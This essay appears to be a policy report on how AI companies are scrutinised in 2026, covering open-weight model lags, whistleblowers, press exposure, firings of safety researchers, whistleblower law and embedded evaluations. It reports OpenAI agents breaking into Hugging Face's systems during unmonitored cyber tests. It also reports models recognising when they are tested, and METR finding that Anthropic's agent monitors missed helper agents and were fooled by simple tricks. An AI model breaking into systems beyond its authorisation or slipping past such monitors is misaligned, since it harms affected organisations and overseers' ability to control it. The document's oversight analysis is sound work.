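The stages have since become much shorter. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks.

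The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights. The assessment gave defenders a few days' warning, but neither institute had the authority to delay the release.

Access through a monitored interface lets a developer stop misuse and still allows some good research, as Betley's discovery shows, but it is less useful for explaining a fault. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss problems they could find by examining its inner workings. It also argues that developers could give auditors this deeper access with limited risk by combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. The main weakness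 of these arrangements is that the developer usually chooses the researchers and can end their access.

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted only part of GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. An ordinary researcher can test how reliably Astra refuses, but has to trust OpenAI and the chosen testers about what the full version can do. Unlike Z.ai, however, OpenAI can widen access gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

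These arrangements do little to widen control over AI. A research agreement lets a scientist examine a model, but only with the company's permission. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. According to *Media Monitor*, she now calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Her view is compatible with the paper, which listed wider control as a benefit of openness but questioned whether the benefits justified the risks for the most capable models.

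### How far behind are open models?

The dispute depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. For example, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a general estimate, based on other organisations' data.

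| Source | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| AISI's trends report | General | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber abilities for models released through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

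A single figure can also hide an important difference. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the best closed models achieved this in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. But open models are often much cheaper to run. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it did not get as far.

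People who worry about misuse see the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. AISI notes that defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, argues in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that the shrinking lag will change the balance between offence and defence. On this view, keeping weights closed gives defenders a few months, and the benefit depends on how they use that time.

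Supporters of open weights can draw a different conclusion from the same figures. If open models catch up in half a year, restricting one company's weights prevents little, and outside researchers can study models that are nearly current. The lag also reduces surprises, because a developer that releases weights six months behind the frontier can learn from the public's experience with closed models of similar ability. That experience is more useful for predicting a model's abilities than its faults, which depend more on how the company trained it.

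If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a model six months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model can. If it doubles every 4.2 months, the model that is behind can handle tasks only about 37 percent as long.

Kokotajlo, in an exchange quoted in the February 2026 post, expects the leading closed systems to become powerful enough to detect and stop a terrorist group using an older open model. The post's author doubts that they will be far enough ahead in time, because models that can help with biological weapons are arriving before any system that can protect people from them. Whether the lag between closed and open models is long enough depends on how long each defence takes. Six months is usually enough to repair a browser and get the update to most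 users, but much too short to develop a vaccine, test it and give it to a whole population.

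## What do journalists and insiders reveal that companies do not?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The New York Times revealed this exchange. OpenAI left the warnings out when it answered a congressman's questions on 31 August, according to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

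This exchange became public only because someone with inside knowledge described it and a reporter published it. Nobody could have found it in a system card or a model's weights.

Exposure of this kind usually depends on several people. An employee tells a reporter what the company is doing, or hands over a document. The reporter checks it, asks the company for a response and publishes the story. Then someone with power over the company, such as a senator, a prosecutor or a large customer, demands a change. The reporter's checking matters because readers can't tell whether an anonymous complaint comes from an honest engineer, a resentful one or a rival. A reporter can learn who the source is, compare the claim with documents and other witnesses, and publish it without naming anyone.

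Sometimes a company drops a denial only after an insider contradicts it. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and changed its story only after a former OpenAI employee spoke up, as Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, recounted in a letter to Sam Altman.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

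In May 2024, several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI and wouldn't say why. Kelsey Piper of Vox discovered one reason for their silence when she obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

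An agreement like this can stay secret for years because everyone who signs it promises not to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI that spring, although he expected refusing to cost him about $1.7 million.

If 200 employees leave and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing to sign, the probability that they all sign is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the secret will probably get out. If a threat to their savings reduces each person's chance of refusing to 0.1 percent, the probability that they all sign rises to 82 percent. Smaller groups also keep secrets better. If 30 people each have a 1 percent chance of talking, the probability that they all stay silent is 74 percent, which supports Kokotajlo's worry about projects that only a few dozen people know about.

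Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day and said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published a second article based on leaked documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes from it. In two cases, OpenAI had given people only seven days to sign a long and complex agreement. When one former employee declined and looked for a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him it could prevent him from selling it. According to Gizmodo, the leaked papers included documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. Altman's signature made his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

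On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" for changing the language only then, NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees, but OpenAI kept the clause where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Few people had publicly confirmed their release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared soon afterwards, so outsiders couldn't easily check how complete the release was.

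OpenAI backed down within a week, before any authority had ordered it to. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more people to pressure AI companies, says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. This is a plausible explanation in OpenAI's case because current employees had just learned what they would have to sign one day.

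In July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors and forbids companies to obstruct reports to it. They said they had filed a complaint that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley then asked the company to show that it wasn't silencing its staff. A group of senators led by Brian Schatz also asked how OpenAI was keeping its public safety commitments, Whistleblower Network News reported. The following spring, Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

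Piper found a contract that discouraged hundreds of people from reporting faults, which may have been more useful than finding a fault in a model. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). They accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, which would have been risky to say under the old agreement.

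### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot answers were acceptable. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and to make some false statements and some racist arguments. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these standards.

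Horwitz asked Meta about the document before he published his story. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, removed the passages about children, and said they had been errors that contradicted its policies. After the story appeared on 14 August, the responses came quickly:

- On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and told Meta to preserve its records.
- On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would answer for harm to children.
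- At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as discussions of suicide and eating disorders.
- On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

The Commission's order was only partly a result of Reuters' reporting, since parents had also sued other chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. But Meta changed its rules before the story appeared, because a reporter had asked about them.

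A leaked document can prove that a company deliberately allowed a behavior, which outside testing cannot do. In April 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters posed as children and drew Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations. Meta dismissed those tests as manufactured and hypothetical. It couldn't say the same about its own leaked rulebook, which showed that staff had considered such behavior and permitted some of it.

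### What employees asked for in 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, some of them anonymously. At a summit in Seoul less than two weeks earlier, 16 companies had promised to assess the risks of their models and report on them publicly. The signatories did not trust the companies to share what they knew voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they asked the companies to:

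- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an expert independent organisation;
- support a culture in which current and former staff can criticise openly;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The fourth request is the most controversial because the employee would judge whether the other methods had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going to the public.

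OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board, and a safety committee that included board members. It also said it had to protect its technology from countries that want to overtake the United States. These points are reasonable, but the two people who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring could apparently reach them without trouble, and a company hotline doesn't help an employee whose complaint is that the company's leaders won't listen.

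### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three had helped write a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

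Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Over the summer, researchers at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed that companies avoid these designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

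On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them.

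The researchers deny that they leaked anything. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, say that they don't know who The Information's source was and that the article damaged their own campaign against less visible reasoning. Each of them also describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Talking to METR was his job.
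- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had authorisation, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and kept his managers informed.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

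Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni calls the stated reasons pretexts.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, its research leaders describe a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers discussed in their letter. They say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgives honest mistakes, and that it had supported the researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI told KJZZ that the violations were repeated and went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. It told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that it had no problem with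 Wang's email access itself. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the additional breach of trust was. They also don't know whether OpenAI would have treated three less outspoken employees the same way. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the publication.

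The evidence supports more than one explanation. OpenAI may have dismissed its critics on a pretext. It may have had a good reason that it can't easily publish, since employers have legal and ethical grounds for keeping personnel matters private. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sceptical of OpenAI's account, accepts that this is possible. Or the company may have run a bad investigation. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

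The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November the company chose METR as one of four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The three also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. Korbak says some have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but employees could have reason to be afraid whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest choice is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing clear rules for talking to outside researchers, as the three have asked it to do.

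On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November.

### What the law protects

Employees who report dangers from AI have some legal protection in California and Europe, and would have more under Grassley's federal bill.

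| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
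| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the EU's AI Act in August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | The employer or an authority, and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |

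Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but the signatories of the 2024 letter complained that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. For example, no law obviously forbids a company from designing a model whose reasoning people can't read, although safety researchers might consider this the most dangerous decision the company made that year.

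SB 53 partly fills the gap because an employee doesn't have to show that the company broke any other law. But the danger must be catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Meta's chatbot rules would not have qualified. SB 53 also excludes most of a company's workforce, so an engineer on a product team who happens to see an alarming test result may have no protection under it.

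The EU directive covers far more people, but it protects only those who report breaches of the law. These can include failures to manage serious AI risks, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce them. The directive also protects some people who go to the press. They usually have to report to an authority first and wait at least three months for a response, unless the danger is imminent or they have good reason to expect retaliation. However, most frontier developers are American, and the directive may not help a researcher fired in San Francisco get their job back.

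The federal bill comes closest to covering dangers that break no law, since it includes a company's failure to respond to them, even if the possible harm isn't catastrophic. Employees could not sign away the bill's protections. But neither the bill nor SB 53 specifically protects people who take their concerns to a newspaper. Under either one, the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives might have a case if the company punished them for the warning, but probably not if it punished them for talking to the New York Times.

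The dismissed researchers may not count as whistleblowers under these laws, since they deny having disclosed anything improperly. Korbak would have a better case relying on the concerns he raised inside OpenAI. Under SB 53, he would have to persuade a court that he reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A lawsuit could therefore force the company to give the detailed explanation that reporters could only request.

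### Evidence from other industries

No one has measured what share of faults at AI companies insiders and journalists expose, because nobody knows how many faults remain hidden. Economists have better data on corporate fraud, pollution and famine relief.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traces 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to whoever first brought each one to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds and the media 13 percent. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent, although finding fraud is much closer to their official duties. No single group exposed most of the frauds, which supports having several kinds of scrutiny.

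They also found that 82 percent of the employees they could identify said the company had fired them, pressured them to quit or significantly changed their duties after they spoke up. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers employees such a reward.

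The study includes only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees expose. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a dangerous model. An accountant who finds invented sales knows that something is wrong, but AI researchers can honestly disagree about whether a test result is alarming.

In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter compared facilities of listed companies in American counties that lost a newspaper with facilities elsewhere, before and after the closure. Violations of federal rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety rose by 1.1 percent, and penalties rose by 15 percent. Newspapers often close in places with other troubles, but the researchers checked for this and did not think a weak local economy explained the result.

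The increase in violations is small, so the study does not suggest that companies behave well only because reporters are watching. Penalties rose more, which may mean that the violations became more serious. Regulators can punish only what they detect, so if they learned of some violations from the newspapers, the true increase would be larger than measured.

In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Tim Besley and Robin Burgess studied whether newspapers make governments act, using data from 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation increased its public distribution of food by about 1 percent, while a state at the 75th percentile increased it by about 2.3 percent. The effect came mainly from newspapers in regional languages, which local voters could read. States with more newspaper readers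 also differ from others in education and wealth, which Besley and Burgess tried to account for.

This evidence is relevant to the final step, in which somebody with power responds. But hungry people know they are hungry, so journalists covering a drought only have to tell politicians and other voters. Journalists covering AI depend much more on insiders, because a person whose data an AI agent has copied may never find out.

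### Objections to leaks and press scrutiny

A company has good reasons to keep some secrets, and it can't easily tell an employee acting on conscience from a spy. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. Disappearing messages would be as useful to a spy as to a safety researcher who wants to keep a conversation private. A fact can also be both a trade secret and a safety concern. If Astra's design makes its reasoning harder to read, anyone who explains the danger in detail also tells rivals something about how the model works.

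This is a good reason to create confidential channels rather than stay silent. An employee could explain the design to a technically trained official bound by secrecy, and the public would need to know only that the model is harder to monitor. Many exposures contain no dangerous secrets. Rivals could not use OpenAI's exit agreements or Meta's rulebook to build a better model. Insiders can also improve security. OpenAI staff had complained since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that foreign governments could steal the company's technology too easily, and some came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

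Reporters also make mistakes, and frightening stories about AI spread quickly. In 2023, many outlets reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The officer who told the story soon explained that he had been describing a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation. The story could be corrected because the air force could deny the event and nobody had evidence for it. When a story is about secret technology, readers can't judge either the report or the denial. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's reporting on Astra "confused", but outsiders couldn't inspect the model's design to see who was right.

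The best protection against such errors is a document that the company confirms or that other people can examine. For example, Piper published parts of OpenAI's agreements, and Meta confirmed that its rulebook was genuine. A story that relies on unnamed people's descriptions of something technical deserves much less confidence, but readers shouldn't ignore it, because the company could settle the question by letting a qualified outsider check.

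A more serious worry is that the public will overreact even to accurate stories. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this happens. People judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, so a vivid story makes it seem more common. They repeat the story, others hear it more often, and politicians come under pressure to act before anyone has measured the risk. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, for example, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors, and power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that this cost society €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution.

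One shocking incident might lead a legislature to ban a useful medical AI system while ignoring a duller but more dangerous problem, such as poor monitoring during training. The Wall Street Journal wrote that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack prepared the way for the first great national panic over AI safety. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher shaken by the report, resigned a few days later with a widely shared warning.

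So far, however, officials have mostly responded to these exposures with letters, inquiries, lawsuits and a voluntary agreement at the White House. This is hard to call an overreaction, given that the agents broke into other organisations' computers. Secrecy may also make a panic worse, because people who learn that a company hid one danger will reasonably wonder what else it has hidden. Kuran and Sunstein wanted expert bodies to assess risks calmly before politicians acted on them. Such bodies need accurate information early, so companies should inform them sooner, but this doesn't justify telling the public less.

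Journalists also have their own interests. Reuters licensed its news to Meta in 2024 for use in the company's chatbot. OpenAI signed similar agreements that May with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, and with Vox Media. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its owners might benefit if the company looked bad. Vox has disclosed that a foundation that helps fund the section where Piper worked belongs to an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

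These ties should make readers cautious, but they didn't stop the reporting. Reuters published Meta's rulebook while it had an agreement with Meta, and the Wall Street Journal investigated OpenAI's dismissals despite News Corp's deal. Having many news organisations with different owners helps, because one may want a story that another is reluctant to print. This helps less with subjects that only a few specialised reporters understand.

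Reporters' dependence on their sources is harder to fix. Sources decide what to leave out, and a company can reward friendly reporters with interviews and early access. Even careful coverage can become unbalanced when one side says more. The three dismissed researchers explained their conduct in detail, while OpenAI gave short statements, so most of what the public knows about the case comes from the people with the most reason to dispute their dismissal. OpenAI chose to say little, but readers should remember that they haven't heard its evidence.

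## Can outside evaluators check a company from within?

Outside evaluators, unlike reporters, can ask a company for its evidence directly. How much they learn depends on what the company agrees to show them, which until 2026 was usually just the model.

### What evaluators can see

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read what it writes. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything in the model and train it further. The employee-like access of an embedded assessment goes beyond all three.

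| Access | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model give dangerous advice if someone words the request unusually? |
| Grey-box | Was the model close to giving a dangerous answer, even though it never gave one in the test? |
| White-box | Could someone who stole the model retrain it to be dangerous? |
| Employee-like | If an agent misbehaved inside the company tonight, would anyone notice and stop it? |

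Short deadlines also limit what outside evaluators can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or find out why a result looked odd.

### Why tests from outside miss internal use

Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. The company may have used the model internally long before then. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as which agents it monitors and how staff respond to an alarm. And the model may recognise that someone is testing it.

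The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates a procedural fault. OpenAI had software that scanned its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble but didn't run it on the cyber evaluations that led to the attack, as Charnock and colleagues explain in their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments for GovAI, a research organisation. OpenAI had separately reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Such a figure can be correct for one category of activity while another goes unmonitored. Evaluators with only the finished model could have tested it for a year without learning about the gap.

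OpenAI says it never intended to release the model mainly responsible. If so, a policy of testing every model before release would not have helped either.

### METR's two assessments at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the software that monitors the company's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the exercise turned up several weaknesses that nobody had known about:

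- The software covered only activity that it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it could fail to recognise some of that.
- Because of a bug, it ignored the helper agents that other agents start up to do part of a task.
- Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even after a warning about the trick.

METR described the first weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal faults a developer has overlooked, and the exercise took one person less than a month. But METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happens after an alarm, such as whether a person looks at it in time.

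In the second assessment, which lasted 11 weeks from mid-August to late October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reviewed test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. This estimate is rough, since Lorica points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

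METR's check on Anthropic's publications may be more useful than the estimate. Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR compared it with a private version and with internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who read only the public report would have had great difficulty discovering this.

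### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic's chief executive made a similar commitment. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the agreements would also help it meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

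The payments in this table come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Paid? | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it | Yes | Covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
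| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No, but it may accept computing credits | Covers one run, with a second assessment under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | No, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | Can't publish results about models that are only for internal use |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR may decide for itself what to look for in the run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed.

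Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

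Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms most candidly. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use. OpenAI must approve each model in advance. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Given these dates, the main reports should appear in 2027. The two organisations also intend to arrange a longer assessment by Transluce for early that year.

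Critics are right that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, since Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

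OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on its approved list. But if such an employee approaches Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive.

This rule could prevent assessors from hearing about problems that management has neglected. Two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If they weren't on the approved list, they could have told Apollo about the executives' reply only with OpenAI's knowledge. The October dismissals may make their colleagues even less willing to do that.

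### Which terms decide whether a fault comes to light

Charnock and colleagues list seven choices that a developer and its evaluators must make before an evaluation begins. Scope, access, duration and timing largely determine whether the evaluators find an unforeseen fault. The legal terms, disclosure rules and escalation procedure determine whether anyone else hears about it and whether the company has to respond.

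Scope probably matters most for faults that nobody has predicted, because a list of agreed questions covers only what somebody has thought to ask. METR's freedom to set its own priorities is therefore valuable, but it applies to a single training run. An assessor with the same scope last summer might have missed the cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators can widen their search only if they can get more information when something surprises them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer provide whatever evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason to them. The Transluce agreement instead leaves the decision to OpenAI.

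A short visit can also miss a fault because it happens at the wrong time. Suppose a software update leaves a gap in a company's monitoring for eight weeks, starting at a random point in the year, and that a visiting evaluator would certainly notice it. A visit of three weeks overlaps with the gap if the gap begins within a particular period of about 11 weeks, so the chances of finding it are:

- one visit a year: 11/52, or about 21 percent;
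- four evenly spaced visits a year: 44/52, or about 85 percent.

These figures are too high because real evaluators will miss some of the gaps that exist while they are there. A permanent team would also have time to follow an unexpected lead, which evaluators with a fixed deadline may ignore. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and note that American meat plants, nuclear power stations and banks already have resident inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to a permanent arrangement of this kind. Unannounced visits are another option, since the company can't prepare for them.

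Even if evaluators find a fault, their agreement with the company may keep it from the public. The GovAI paper describes one possible term that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before anyone publishes the findings. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but everyone else would lose most of the benefit, because companies could block the worst reports.

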